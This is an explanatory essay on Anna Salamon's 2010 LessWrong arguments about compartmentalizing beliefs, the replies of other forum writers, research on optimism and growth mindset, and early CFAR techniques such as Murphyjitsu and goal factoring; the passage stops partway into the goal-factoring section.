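# Anna Salamon on compartmentalization: when keeping beliefs apart helps or hurts

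## September 2010: the argument for joining beliefs up

Compartmentalization means keeping beliefs, goals or skills apart in one mind, so that what a person knows in one setting does not change what they expect or do in another. The usual example is a scientist who weighs evidence carefully in the laboratory but not outside it. Some people regard this separation as a defect that training can repair, while others think it limits the damage a bad idea can do.

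Much of this argument took place on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning. Scott Alexander, a blogger in its community, recalled in 2021 that people interested in biases and decision-making began to gather around 2007, centred on the group blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. The forum's founding texts were the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members used "rationality" for both the skill of forming accurate beliefs (epistemic rationality) and the skill of choosing actions that achieve one's goals (instrumental rationality).

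In 2010 Anna Salamon worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that Yudkowsky had co-founded to study the future of artificial intelligence and its dangers. She later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. In *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 September 2010, Salamon (2010) argued that the forum's techniques for forming accurate beliefs were mostly techniques for removing barriers between parts of the mind. She also argued that people would act more effectively if they applied these techniques to more of the mind.

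### A web of beliefs

Salamon was building on an essay about taking ideas seriously that Will Newsome had posted that August. Newsome belonged to the same small circle, and his June 2010 post *Virtue Ethics for Consequentialists* opens with the latest intellectual fashion at the house of the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows.

Newsome pictured a person's beliefs as a web, something like a Bayesian network, where each belief has a probability and lines join the beliefs that affect each other. Taking an idea seriously means changing one belief and then adjusting every other belief and action it affects.

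In an invented example, a homeowner thinks there is a 10% chance that her house stands on a flood plain. She puts the chance of a flooded basement within ten years at 80% if it does and 10% if it doesn't, so her overall estimate should be 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17%. After seeing a council map, she raises the chance that she lives on a flood plain to 60%. Her estimate for the basement should then rise to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%. Leaving it at 17% would be a failure of epistemic rationality, while working out the 52% and still leaving the family photographs in the basement would be a failure of instrumental rationality.

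Newsome's main example was the Singularity, the idea that machines more intelligent than people will one day transform the world. He wrote that almost anyone who met this idea would find it neat and go back to studying something else, but Yudkowsky saw at once that it affected everything else he believed. Newsome thought that society and LessWrong itself also gave too little weight to existential risks, molecular nanotechnology, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and a possible world economic collapse. He warned that some ideas are bad for the mental health of people who pursue them, and that it can be wiser to leave those alone.

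He later added a line at the top of the essay saying, without explaining why, that he no longer endorsed it. It is therefore unclear whether he had given up the picture of the web, the list of ideas or the advice to follow ideas wherever they lead. Salamon does not discuss the Singularity in her post. She adopted the picture of the web and asked why changes so often fail to spread through it.

### Two problems for a designer of minds

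Salamon answers by asking the reader to design an intelligent creature, one that learns by repeating whatever brings it reward.

The designer can give the creature a goal only through some inner indicator that the goal is being met. The creature will then learn whatever raises the indicator, including tricks that raise it without meeting the goal. Salamon calls these tricks wireheading, a word that comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. Her example is a creature that is rewarded by signs of its own status. It can get the reward by earning status, but also by surrounding itself with admirers or convincing itself that it has understood something important that everyone else missed.

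The creature also has trouble using evidence. When it learns something new, it ought to revise its expectations about all similar events, but it doesn't know which events are similar. It has too many beliefs and too little time to check them all.

A mind with 1,000 beliefs has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs to compare, which would take almost six days without sleep at one second per pair. Even then, it could not be sure that its beliefs agree, because three beliefs can conflict when no two of them do. For example, any two of "the keys are in the car or in the kitchen", "they are not in the car" and "they are not in the kitchen" can be true together, but all three cannot. A thousand beliefs make more than 166 million groups of three, and conflicts can also involve four or more beliefs.

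Kaj Sotala (2010), in *Compartmentalization as a passive phenomenon*, had made a related point on LessWrong that March. He suggested that compartmentalization may be the natural state of a mind and that joining beliefs up may be what takes effort, although people tend to talk about compartmentalization as something a person does. There are so many possible connections that most of them never occur to anyone. A commenter under his post related this to computer science, where checking whether a set of statements in simple logic can all be true together is an NP-complete problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is harder for richer logics, and for full predicate logic no general method can exist.

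### Six kinds of wall

As far as Salamon could tell, evolution faced both of the designer's problems and solved neither completely. She traces six kinds of compartmentalization to these problems. Three arise by accident, because evidence does not reach everything it should, and the other three develop through reward.

The clearest accidental case is an abstract belief that fails to change a concrete expectation. A person can learn the logical rule modus tollens (if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false) and still fail the Wason card test. The usual version has four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, and most people miss the 7. Salamon's other examples are someone who understands the conservation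 of energy but still feels afraid when a bowling ball hurtles towards them, and someone who knows that there are no ghosts but can still expect one in a haunted house.

Goals can fail to connect in the same way. A person may want to lose weight and be able to list the benefits, yet have no concrete picture of what would be different afterwards or what to do about it this afternoon. Salamon explains this with a distinction that was common on the forum, between far mode, which is abstract belief held in words, and near mode, which is concrete expectation that affects feelings and actions. A goal held only in far mode doesn't influence behaviour. The commenter pjeby, replying to a reader of Salamon's post, compared the modes to two programming languages and recommended translating between them by imagining a single occasion in sensory detail and noticing what one expects to feel.

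Salamon calls the last accident a failure to flush garbage. People keep working towards a subgoal after it has stopped serving the original goal, as a student might finish a qualification for a career she has already given up. The same happens with beliefs when people keep discussing a concept that no longer leads them to expect anything in particular.

Compartments created by reward begin with distorted reward signals. If someone enjoys thinking that he does important research, any habit that produces this feeling will grow stronger. The habit may be crude wishful thinking, or it may be a subtler preference for certain books, certain people to argue with, or one angle on a question over another. This affects beliefs, as when a researcher decides that his latest theory deserves the rest of his career. It also affects actions. Salamon's example is a man who has always typed with two fingers,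 likes to think that he uses effective methods, and so concludes that typing with two fingers is effective.

A person may stop thinking about a subject altogether if enough unwelcome information piles up around it. LessWrong writers call such a subject an ugh field. Ugh fields can affect beliefs, as when people avoid the weak points of their own views for so long that they become worse at examining them than an unbiased child would be. They can also affect actions, as when people never take a dance class because every lesson would remind them that they cannot dance.

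In the sixth kind, wireheading crowds out other thoughts and actions. People spend their thinking time rehearsing why they are right instead of thinking something new. They go through the motions of studying and feel diligent without checking whether they have learned anything, or they choose opponents they usually beat.

These kinds overlap. Salamon had classed the thought "I don't care about dating anyhow" as distorted reward, but a commenter replied that it looked more like an ugh field, meaning avoidance of a painful subject. She agreed that an ugh field was also involved.

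### Why the bill stays unpaid

In a footnote, Salamon asks why a creature that learns from reward would keep fooling itself if facing the facts brings more reward in the long run. Her example is an unpaid bill. She partly blames hyperbolic discounting, the human tendency to value a reward much less as soon as it involves any delay. But she guesses that the larger cause is what programmers call local hill-climbing. A hill-climbing program makes any small change that improves its result and stops when no small change does, so it can miss a much better result further away.

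An example with invented numbers shows how the two explanations differ. Suppose opening the envelope causes 3 units of discomfort, paying the bill causes another 2, and the next day brings 20 units of relief. The whole path is worth 20 − 5 = 15. A learner that considers only the next step compares −3 for opening the envelope with 0 for watching television, so it watches television. It would do the same if the relief were 2,000 units, because its comparison leaves out the relief.

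A hyperbolic discounter does see the relief but values it less because it comes later. With a common formula, a reward of 20 that is one day away is worth 20 / (1 + 1) = 10 today. That exceeds the 5 units of discomfort, so the discounter pays the bill. Salamon remarks that a bill gets harder to think about the longer one has avoided it, so suppose that each day of delay adds half a unit of shame to opening the envelope. After ten days the discomfort has risen to 10, which equals the discounted relief, and the discounter stalls too.

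The discounter needs the relief to come sooner or the pain to shrink, while the hill-climber mainly needs to see the path. Salamon's advice fits the hill-climber. Because conscious thought can look past the first step, she advises searching for such paths and picturing the reward at the end.

Her explanation has a gap, though. One learner she has in mind, the temporal difference learner, is a program that passes the value of a late reward back to the steps that led to it, a little further each time it completes the path. Most adults have paid hundreds of bills, so the relief of paying should by now have made the envelope look attractive, or at least tolerable. Perhaps the shame of a long delay makes each overdue bill feel like a new situation, but Salamon does not say so. Without some such addition, the footnote explains a beginner's avoidance better than an adult's.

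### Four strategies

Salamon thought that much of LessWrong and of the self-help and business literature consisted of ways to use the whole mind on a problem. She sorted them into four strategies. She did not say which kind of wall each strategy was for, but her examples mostly make it clear.

One remedy is to find something to protect, Yudkowsky's phrase for a goal in the outside world that a person cares about deeply. The self-help author Napoleon Hill called it a "definite major purpose". This works mainly against distorted reward and wireheading, because someone who wants a sick friend to recover gains little from feeling well informed about the illness. Picturing the goal in detail also helps with goals that have never reached near mode. One commenter warned that the purpose could become the one thing its owner refuses to question, so it too has to stay open to new information.

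Salamon recommends plain wording to break down the accidental walls between beliefs. "Aunt Jane is dead" hurts more than "Aunt Jane passed away", she writes, because more of the brain understands it. She recommends the same bluntness for goals and for gaps in one's knowledge, as in "Damn, I don't know calculus". She also tells readers to update their whole web of beliefs and goals. This raises her second design problem again, because nobody can update the whole web, so people need a way to choose which parts to check. A commenter under Sotala's post had asked for a quick way to rank beliefs by how much depends on them, to know when a laborious check is worth making. The person he was replying to had no answer, and Salamon's post doesn't give one either.

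She suggests dealing with ugh fields by making the painful thought less painful. A person can leave a line of retreat by working out how they would live with the unwelcome answer if it turned out to be true. She also recommends two short texts that LessWrong members recited to themselves. The litany of Gendlin is a reminder that whatever is true is already true, and that admitting it makes nothing worse. The litany of Tarski expresses a wish to believe something if it is true and to disbelieve it if it is not. For a frightening to-do list, she recommends replacing vague goals with concrete next actions.

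Salamon applied this advice in her reply to a reader who kept making mistakes in mathematical proofs because they wanted to save time. She first asked whether the hurry came from other plans for the day, worry about the remaining problems, or feeling stupid whenever the answer did not come at once. She then suggested remedies for these causes, such as reserving a block of time that could not be spent on anything else, or writing down separate times for the day's other tasks so that they would stop distracting the reader.

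The remaining strategy is to learn the common patterns and build habits, "and perhaps identity", around correcting them. Her example is the failure to write off sunk costs, which keeps people pursuing subgoals that no longer serve a purpose. Identity is a strange tool to recommend after the first half of the post, because "I am someone who corrects my biases" is a pleasant thing to believe about oneself, and people who learn from reward will find easy ways to keep believing it. One reader reported catching himself in status-seeking patterns, often several times a day, and stopping them. He was not sure whether he stopped because the patterns did not serve what he cared about or because he thought of himself as a rationalist.

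### One mechanism or several

Salamon reports no experiment. She argues from the story of the designer and from examples that most readers will recognize, of which only the Wason test comes from a laboratory. The story shows that a creature built in a certain way would have these faults, but people may have them for a different reason, since quite different designs could produce the same behaviour. One grateful reader wrote that he suffered from every failure of action on her list of ugh fields, which is some evidence that she describes real habits but very little evidence about what causes them. The agreement between LessWrong and self-help books is weaker support still, because appealing advice can spread as easily as advice that works.

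Calling something "wireheading" also requires knowing what the person really wants. Salamon concedes in another footnote that people come to value many things that began as predictors of reward, such as skill in number theory or the esteem of a particular person, and that some of these probably count as real preferences. If a man truly wants his mother's approval, he isn't manipulating an indicator when he seeks it. We therefore can't use the theory to distinguish self-deception from success until we have decided which wants are genuine, and the theory contains no method for deciding that.

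It matters more whether "compartmentalization" names one thing. Salamon's hope that the same techniques will improve both belief and action is most plausible if a single fault lies behind both. Her six kinds seem related but distinct. The bowling ball example involves a fast reaction that ignores theory, while the two-fingered typist has a motive for his mistake. The man who picks weak opponents is wasting his evenings, but he may not be keeping any beliefs apart. JenniferRM, a commenter under Salamon's post, suspected that people in the discussion were arguing past each other because each had a different mental process in mind. She thought an athlete who shuts out distractions just before a performance is doing something very different from a person who calmly estimates the result three days ahead.

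Sotala's main example shows how easily one can confuse failing to connect two facts with hiding one of them from oneself. He had read about two students who phoned 30 people and asked what happens to a pen dropped on the Moon. About 47% correctly said that it falls. The students asked those who got it wrong why the Apollo astronauts had not floated away. About a fifth then changed their answer, and about half replied that the astronauts wore heavy boots. Sotala called the survey unscientific, and only 16 people got the question wrong, so about eight mentioned boots. The wording may also have misled some people, since two of the three possible answers had the pen floating. But his reading is plausible, because nobody gains anything by hiding the Moon's gravity from themselves. These people had never connected the two facts, and many did not know enough physics to connect them even when someone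 mentioned both.

Salamon's accidental kinds of compartmentalization allow for all this. She and Sotala differ over the rest, because he suspected that people actively wall off beliefs in only a minority of cases, while she writes mostly about the kinds that reward produces. Neither offers a count. An experiment could begin to settle the matter by telling people the fact they have failed to use and varying whether they will like the conclusion. People who have merely missed a connection should accept welcome and unwelcome conclusions about equally often, provided they know enough to follow the reasoning. People who keep beliefs apart because doing so is rewarding should avoid the conclusion mainly when it is unwelcome.

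## Autumn 2010: the case for walls and Salamon's safeguards

In her September post, Salamon gave many reasons to take down the walls between beliefs and almost none to keep them. Other LessWrong writers had already given some reasons to keep them. Most people hold a few bad ideas but rarely act on them, and these writers feared that someone who learned to act on every belief would act on the bad ones too.

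### Blind spots that protect

Phil Goetz compared the danger to immune failure in *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009), and Salamon took up the comparison again a decade later. He argued that every culture carries dangerous memes (ideas that spread from person to person), along with habits and blind spots that keep people from acting on them. He called these habits antibodies.

His first example was the writer A. J. Jacobs, who spent a year trying to follow every commandment in the Bible. Jacobs found that many of the rules are impossible, illegal or embarrassing to follow today, and that this bothered very few of the Americans who call the Bible the word of God. People who grow up with a religion learn which parts they may ignore. Goetz thought that people who convert after about age 20 are often more zealous because they have not learned this. When he was growing up, missionaries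 told stories of new converts who refused to be taught by women, or who prayed and assumed that God would do what they asked. The listeners laughed a little, although the converts were only taking the text literally.

The antibodies are usually illogical, which is why reasoning can destroy them. A man who believes in hell but never thinks about it is inconsistent. He can become consistent by dropping the belief or by living in terror of hell, and wanting to be consistent gives him no reason to choose one over the other. Goetz concluded that removing one false belief can make a person's reasoning worse, because that belief may have been limiting the effect of another.

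Goetz's evidence is thin. A commenter pointed out that converting takes zeal, so converts would be more zealous even if antibodies did not exist. Goetz also suggested that radical Islam comes from students who learn at Western universities to follow beliefs to their conclusions and then apply the habit to the Koran. He cited a 2005 count of 75 Muslim terrorists, of whom more than half had attended a Western college and only 9% a madrassa. But having lived in the West also makes it easier to plan an attack there, which alone could produce such a figure.

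One of Goetz's examples counts against keeping the walls. Americans long believed that all people are equal while keeping slaves and denying women the vote, and he lists this among the blind spots that stop people from acting on a powerful idea. Here the blind spot caused the harm and the people who took the idea seriously were right, so a wall helps only to the extent that the idea it blocks is bad.

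Goetz offered two rules of thumb. People should be careful when they find themselves departing from everyone around them, although he thought most people are already too careful about this. They should also listen to their feelings, since a conclusion that seems repulsive may be a sign that they have lost some protection.

### The warship

The commenter rwallace made a broader argument in August 2010, in reply to Newsome's essay on taking ideas seriously. He wrote that minds, like warships, have compartments because "it limits the spread of damage". He argued that everyone ends up with some mistaken ideas and needs a way to contain them.

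rwallace's example was *Darwin's Black Box*, in which the biochemist Michael Behe argued that gradual evolution could not have produced the molecular machinery of life. rwallace said he had refuted each of the book's careful arguments in five minutes of armchair thought. He blamed Behe's religion for the failure, and thought that a scientist who said "I have faith in God" and kept this apart from his work would have avoided the error. He added that becoming an atheist would have prevented this mistake but would not protect anyone from the next one.

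rwallace did not show that faith led Behe to his conclusion. Even if it did, a bulkhead stops traffic in both directions. It would have kept the faith out of the biochemistry, but it would also have kept the biochemistry from correcting anything in the faith. A later commenter objected that evolution did not put compartments in on purpose, as shipbuilders do with bulkheads, and that they may simply be a mind's natural state, as Sotala had suggested. The compartments could still limit damage, but nobody should expect to find them in the right places.

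rwallace also turned the argument on Newsome's main example. He called the Singularity a mistaken idea, and one that does immense harm to people who fail to compartmentalize it. He gave no reason for thinking it mistaken, and the advice depends on that judgement. If machines more intelligent than people are coming, the same wall keeps a person from preparing for them. Under Goetz's post, another commenter had described the Singularity Institute with approval, as a group of nerds who really did take seriously the notion of saving the world.

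### Old knowledge and new claims

Salamon quoted the warship argument on 17 September, in a comment under *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, and conceded much of it. Someone who believes in heaven and hell but rarely thinks about them will act fairly normally, she wrote, while someone who thinks through the consequences might let fear of hell govern everything. She still thought most LessWrong readers could avoid such harm. In her view, the harm happens when people let a new claim overwrite what they already know, as when someone adopts a simple evolutionary theory of dating and forgets what has actually worked on dates.

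She therefore advised people to keep their intuitions in mind even when they can't say where they come from, and not to assume that a belief they can put into words must be correct. She also advised them to remember that evidence points in several directions instead of reducing it to a single conclusion. Finally, she suggested asking what most people would do, or what they would do themselves if they compartmentalized more, and doing that if it looks like the better bet.

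A reader called orthonormal had done something similar after losing his religious faith. He kept his old ethics until he found very good reasons to change parts of them, and he believed this had limited the damage during a nihilist period. He eventually gave up the major ethical beliefs that really had rested on the religion.

His rule is easier to apply than Salamon's because it tells a person what to do while they are still confused. Hers relies on the same reasoning that may have gone wrong to decide which bet is better. For example, a man newly terrified of hell can ask what most people would do and conclude that most people are damned.

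### Five skills

Six weeks later Salamon gave a fuller answer in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010). She began by observing that people avoid thinking about some subjects because the truth might hurt, and about others because they expect to reason their way to something false. She admitted that the second worry made her hesitate over puzzles such as Pascal's wager. She called the policy of avoiding such subjects "Ostrich Theory" and granted that it often works.

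Her examples of people who would have done better not to theorize included most early Communists and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with letter bombs. She also mentioned people who go to great lengths to keep kosher, and friends so strict about literal honesty that they refused to click on video game user agreements. She thought Kaczynski's beliefs were about as crazy as other people's, and that he was unusual mainly because he acted on them. Most people act from habit, feeling or imitation and invent the reasons afterwards, so their bad theories do little damage.

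Salamon compares explicit reasoning to a friend who is often wrong but is dangerous only to people who don't know his limitations. In a footnote she reports Yudkowsky's view that studies show people cannot discount bad advice in this way, but she thinks keeping a record of when the friend was right should at least help.

Salamon recommends five skills. The first is to recognize knowledge that people have but can't state, including knowledge contained in customs. She advises judging customs by their results, since people can do sensible things for incoherent reasons. One commenter went further and proposed that people copy the beliefs and actions of colleagues who live tolerable lives. Another answered that this works only while enough people are trying to find the right answer, and that people who copy the average can't do better than average.

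She also tells people to plan for errors in their best theories. They should make predictions from several independent angles, search for evidence that they are wrong as hard as they would if their lives depended on someone else's theory, and include safeguards and alternatives in their plans.

Her third skill is to distrust rapid changes of belief, based on a rule of probability. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold after seeing new evidence. Suppose a reader gives a theory a 30% chance of being true and thinks a coming study has a one-in-three chance of raising her estimate to 50%. She must then expect it to fall to 20% otherwise, because 1/3 × 50 + 2/3 × 20 = 30. If she could predict that the study would raise her estimate whatever it found, she should raise it now.

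Salamon applied the rule to books, arguing that if reading a view's advocates would predictably move someone towards it, that person should move already. The commenter Alexflint objected that enough books and enough of the right company would move him towards almost any view. This is a real difficulty because nobody can move in advance towards two opposite views. A predictable shift is evidence for a view only if the books are more persuasive when the view is true, and otherwise shows only that the reader is suggestible.

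The fourth skill is to let abstract beliefs and concrete expectations correct each other. Salamon imagines a supporter of Communism who gets a sinking feeling in his stomach while touring Stalin's Russia and should ask what the feeling is about. The last skill is to take some priorities from ordinary wants. For example, someone hopelessly confused about the foundations of ethics will still want to pull a baby off a train track. Salamon writes that people get into trouble when they adopt a "goal" that isn't theirs, such as an average of everyone's happiness, and then dread what it requires.

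### When acting on a belief pays

Salamon mentions a person who might risk their life savings on a business or an election result they are "99% confident" about. Such confidence can go wrong, as in the invented case of a fruit grower who is convinced that her orchard no longer needs spraying. If she stops, she will gain 1 unit if she is right and lose 10 to pests if she is wrong. If the probability that she is right is p, her expected gain is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10, which is positive only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%.

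She feels 99% sure, so she expects 0.99 − 0.10 = +0.89. But if only 60% of the things she feels this sure about are true, her real expectation is 0.60 − 4.00 = −3.4. A neighbour who holds the same opinion but never acts on it stays at 0, so his wall leaves him 3.4 units better off than her, even though his opinion is no better.

The grower could also protect herself with a trial. If she stops spraying a tenth of her trees for one season, she can lose at most 1. If those trees stay healthy, she can stop spraying the rest the next year, so over time she still collects nearly the whole gain. The threshold falls to 50%, and at her true rate of 60% she can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. The advice to build safeguards into plans can therefore replace a wall, even for people who never learn how overconfident they are.

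Small trials do not always help. Someone who bets a tenth as much on an election reduces both the possible winnings and the possible losses, and still needs to be right 91% of the time. Trials help when a person can learn at little risk before acting. Beliefs about the afterlife or a one-time catastrophe can't be tested this way, so the outcome of acting on them depends on how well people judge their own reliability.

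### Too much reasoning or too much idealism

The commenter cousin_it thought Salamon had misread her examples. He argued that people who keep kosher or die in religious wars are putting ideals above personal gain, and are not necessarily reasoning more than anyone else. He considered reasoning in pursuit of one's own interests much safer, because he would stop any crazy habit that failed to help him.

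Michael Vassar, to whom Salamon credits many of the post's points, strongly disagreed, saying that people do die in religious wars because of abnormally explicit reasoning. Another commenter tried to combine the two views by arguing that the ideal of consistency is itself dangerous. In this account, people adopt a principle that works in one setting and extend it to another, where they override a twinge of conscience to keep the principle consistent. Others doubted that theory matters much in such wars and suspected that people mostly want to belong, to feel superior or to take territory.

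The best evidence against cousin_it came from a commenter who had joined a multi-level marketing company, a business in which sellers earn money partly by recruiting other sellers. The commenter had reasoned their way into it, and "it was all very logical", while friends and family could offer only rules of thumb in reply. The commenter lost a year and most of those friends, and left after months of doubt, when a book that the company itself recommended made the problem obvious. People don't generally join such companies out of idealism, but the story still supports part of cousin_it's argument, because a person who is losing money and friends gets a signal to stop, even if it takes a year to work, while a person sacrificing for the next world gets no such signal.

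### The golfer's useful falsehood

All these critics feared that reasoning would lead people to false conclusions, but some commenters worried that true conclusions could also do harm. One argued that a person may be happier with an idealized picture of a parent, and that an observant believer who stops believing must either pretend or lose a community. pjeby, who had compared near and far mode to programming languages, went further under *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, claiming that accurate beliefs about their own ability make people perform worse.

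His example was a golfer who tries to anticipate a hole-in-one on every shot. Most shots will fall short, but he thought they would be better than if the golfer had anticipated an average one. For this to work, the part of the mind that knows the odds must not interfere. He cited Richard Wiseman's research on people who believe they are lucky, and proposed a new litany in which a person wishes to believe whatever brings them what they want.

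Salamon first answered that the walls needed to protect a false belief might weaken a person's ability to think and act with the whole mind, but she gave no evidence for this. Her better reply was that pjeby had used "anticipation" to mean both predicting and aiming. A golfer can picture the ball going in and aim for that wholeheartedly without predicting that it will. If she predicted it, she would bet heavily on the shot and be shocked if she missed. An aim is neither true nor false, so it cannot conflict with what she knows about her odds.

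pjeby replied that keeping the picture apart from the betting odds is exactly what he meant by compartmentalization. Richard Kennaway, who had shot for a county pistol team, did not think belief was involved at all. When he aimed at a target, thinking about whether he would hit it was only a distraction. He suspected that coaches recommend visualization because it keeps the mind harmlessly busy while the body does the work. JenniferRM, who had separated concentration before a shot from calm forecasting days ahead, added that the golfer relies on correct predictions in both cases, since a mistaken idea about technique will spoil the shot.

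Much of this disagreement is about what "compartmentalizing" means. If it includes a golfer ignoring the odds for ten seconds, then everybody needs to do it and Salamon had no reason to object. But pjeby also made a factual claim. When JenniferRM suggested that people could manage their attention without false beliefs, pjeby cited Martin Seligman's research, in which optimists outperform realists at tasks that need long practice. He had already cited Carol Dweck's work on students who believe they can improve.

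### Testing optimism

When optimists do better, their optimism may be a cause of their success or a result of it. To find out which, an experimenter has to make some people more optimistic at random. In *Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) gave people a short practice test and then told them to expect a good or a poor result on the real one, regardless of how they had done. This feedback changed people's expectations. In the age-guessing experiment, for instance, those told to expect a good result thought they would get 66% right, while the others thought they would get 44%.

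The last column below shows the effect size d, the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Task | People tested | Told to expect a good result | Told to expect a poor result | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages from photographs | 102 | 42.7% correct | 39.4% correct | 0.24 |
| Mathematics, online | 203 | 45.3% correct | 44.0% correct | 0.06 |
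| Mathematics, in person | 109 | 54.4% correct | 54.0% correct | 0.02 |
| Finding Waldo in 12 crowded pictures | 310 | 5.57 found | 5.29 found | 0.11 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In a further mathematics experiment, the pessimistic group did better, with 45% correct against 38%, probably because it happened to contain slightly better mathematicians. The average effect across all five comparisons, weighted by the number of people in each, is about 0.01, plus or minus roughly 0.13. Onlookers expected a much larger effect, guessing that the optimists would score 61% on the age test and the pessimists 47%.

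The optimistic group did search for Waldo longer than the other group (15.0 minutes against 12.4), a significant difference (d = 0.31). This is the best support for pjeby's claim that optimists gain mainly because they keep practising. The optimistic group found only about 5% more Waldos in a fifth more time, but a test this short can't show what the same persistence would do over years.

Research on golf itself gives him little support. A month before the thread, Golf Digest's *Lucky Charms* (2010) reported a German study in which people sank 35% more putts with a ball they had been told was lucky. Calin-Jageman and Caldwell (2014), in *Replication of the Superstition and Performance Study*, repeated the experiment twice with many more people, and those with the lucky ball putted almost exactly as well as the rest. Scientific American described a study in which golfers putted better after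 hearing that a professional had owned their putter, but it had only 41 students in two groups. Another study reported that people putt better when someone raises their expectations. FORRT's *Enhanced expectancies facilitate golf putting*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one attempt to reproduce that result, by Murphy and colleagues in 2025, which failed.

Studies that follow the same people over time also suggest that confidence mostly reflects past success. Sitzmann and Yeo combined many of them in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain* (2013). A person's confidence had a correlation of 0.23 with their next performance, but this fell to 0.06 once the researchers allowed for people's tendency to become both better and more confident with practice. In an air-traffic-control exercise described in *An examination of the dynamic relationship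 between self-efficacy and performance* (2006), people even did worse when they felt more confident, perhaps because they relaxed.

### Growth mindset in schools

Dweck's work can be tested over a longer period, because researchers have taught many thousands of pupils that ability can grow and then looked at their grades. In *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Work*, Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022) found no significant effect in the 13 studies shown to have changed pupils' beliefs (d = 0.04). In the six best studies, with 13,571 pupils, d was 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.06 to 0.10. They attributed the apparent benefits to poor design, faulty reporting and bias.

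Other researchers dispute this. Gazmuri (2025), in *Can growth mindset interventions improve academic achievement*, describes a rival analysis by Burnette and colleagues, who found an average effect of 0.09. The effect was 0.14 among the pupils they expected to benefit most when schools delivered the lessons properly. Tipton and colleagues reanalysed Macnamara and Burgoyne's data with Burnette's method and also got 0.09. Macnamara and Burgoyne replied that their critics had changed the data as well as the method. Even among their six best studies, at least two had lost close to 60% of their pupils.

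Gazmuri graded 24 randomized trials by size, missing data and quality of measurement, rather than averaging good and bad studies together. In the strongest trials, she found effects between −0.01 and 0.065. Of the four highly trustworthy trials without a conflict of interest, two showed no effect and two showed a very small one.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. An effect of 0.02 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 51st, and an effect of 0.14 to about the 56th. The larger effect might justify a cheap lesson for struggling pupils, though *Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries* (2025) notes that Burnette's team expected the effects of future programmes to range from −0.08 to 0.35. Neither figure would show that false beliefs are useful, because pupils who think they can improve with effort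 are mostly right.

pjeby's golfer may still be doing something sensible, since none of these experiments tested whether it helps to picture a shot just before playing it. They do undermine his claim that people need to overrate themselves. A placebo experiment suggests why the claim seems so convincing. In *Placebo and nocebo interventions impact perceived but not actual proprioceptive accuracy* (2024), researchers raised some people's expectations about a test of how well they could sense the position of their own bodies. Those people thought they had done better than the others did, but their actual accuracy was no different. By Salamon's definition this is close to wireheading, because the feeling of success improved and the performance did not.

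## 2012 to 2019: what CFAR taught and why people resist

Salamon's 2010 post recommended techniques without testing them, and two years later she helped found an organization that could test them on people. Julia Galef recalls on her website's *about me* page that in late 2011 she heard that friends of friends in Berkeley, California, had secured funding for a non-profit to improve human rationality. They asked her to join, and CFAR began in early 2012. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Center for Applied Rationality* lists Salamon, Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as the founders. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Galef's *The Scout Mindset*, Scott Alexander writes that learning about biases had not seemed to help people much, so CFAR ran dozens of workshops to find out what did.

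In September 2013, after a year and a half of this work, Galef wrote in *Three ways CFAR has changed my view of rationality* that she had come to think less about the divide between epistemic and instrumental rationality, though she said she was not speaking for her colleagues. She compared the two to physics and engineering, and compared the skills CFAR taught, such as picturing things in detail or noticing an emotion, to the mathematics that both subjects need. Salamon had also hoped that the same techniques would help with both belief and action, but she expected this because she thought both suffered from the same fault, while Galef's view requires only that both use the same skills.

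Galef also thought of the mind more as a set of modules that are often poorly coordinated. One person can hold several contradictory "beliefs" or "wants", so people often have to find the contradiction before they can use new evidence or make plans. CFAR spent far more time on emotions than LessWrong did, partly because an uneasy feeling can show that explicit reasoning has left something out.

### Expecting a plan to fail

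"Inner simulator" is CFAR's name for a person's intuitive sense of how things usually go. People rely on it when they catch a falling pen, or when they can tell from the way a friend enters a room that she is upset. *Murphyjitsu*, a chapter of CFAR's workshop handbook, explains how to use this sense to check a plan.

The planner chooses a goal and writes down concrete steps and deadlines. She then imagines getting a message some months later that the plan has failed, and notices how surprised she is. If she is shocked, she keeps the plan. If not, she asks what most likely went wrong, adds one action to prevent it, and imagines the improved plan failing too. Someone who intends to run before work may find that failure would not surprise her, because she would stay in bed on the first wet morning. She arranges to meet a neighbour at the corner, repeats the exercise, and remembers that the neighbour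 is away for most of February.

This addresses the gap between far mode and near mode, but mostly in cases like the runner's, where the gut expectation is right and the written plan ignores it. In Salamon's 2010 examples, the abstract belief was usually right and the gut expectation wrong, as with the person who knows there are no ghosts.

Just asking people to be pessimistic does not seem to be enough. In one experiment the chapter describes, 37 psychology students predicted how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as possible. They said 48.6 days on average and took 55.5. Other research found that people think of more ways an outcome could happen when they imagine it already has. Nobody has formally tested the whole technique, though, and it can only be as good as the planner's experience. For example, many drivers slam on the brakes the first time they skid on ice,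 because braking has always stopped the car before.

### Taking an activity apart

Salamon and Smith taught an early form of goal factoring at CFAR's first workshop, in May 2012. The handbook chapter *Goal Factoring* illustrates it with the example of Smith, who was teaching, writing dissertations, running seminars and commuting between two cities, and resented the hours he spent grading.

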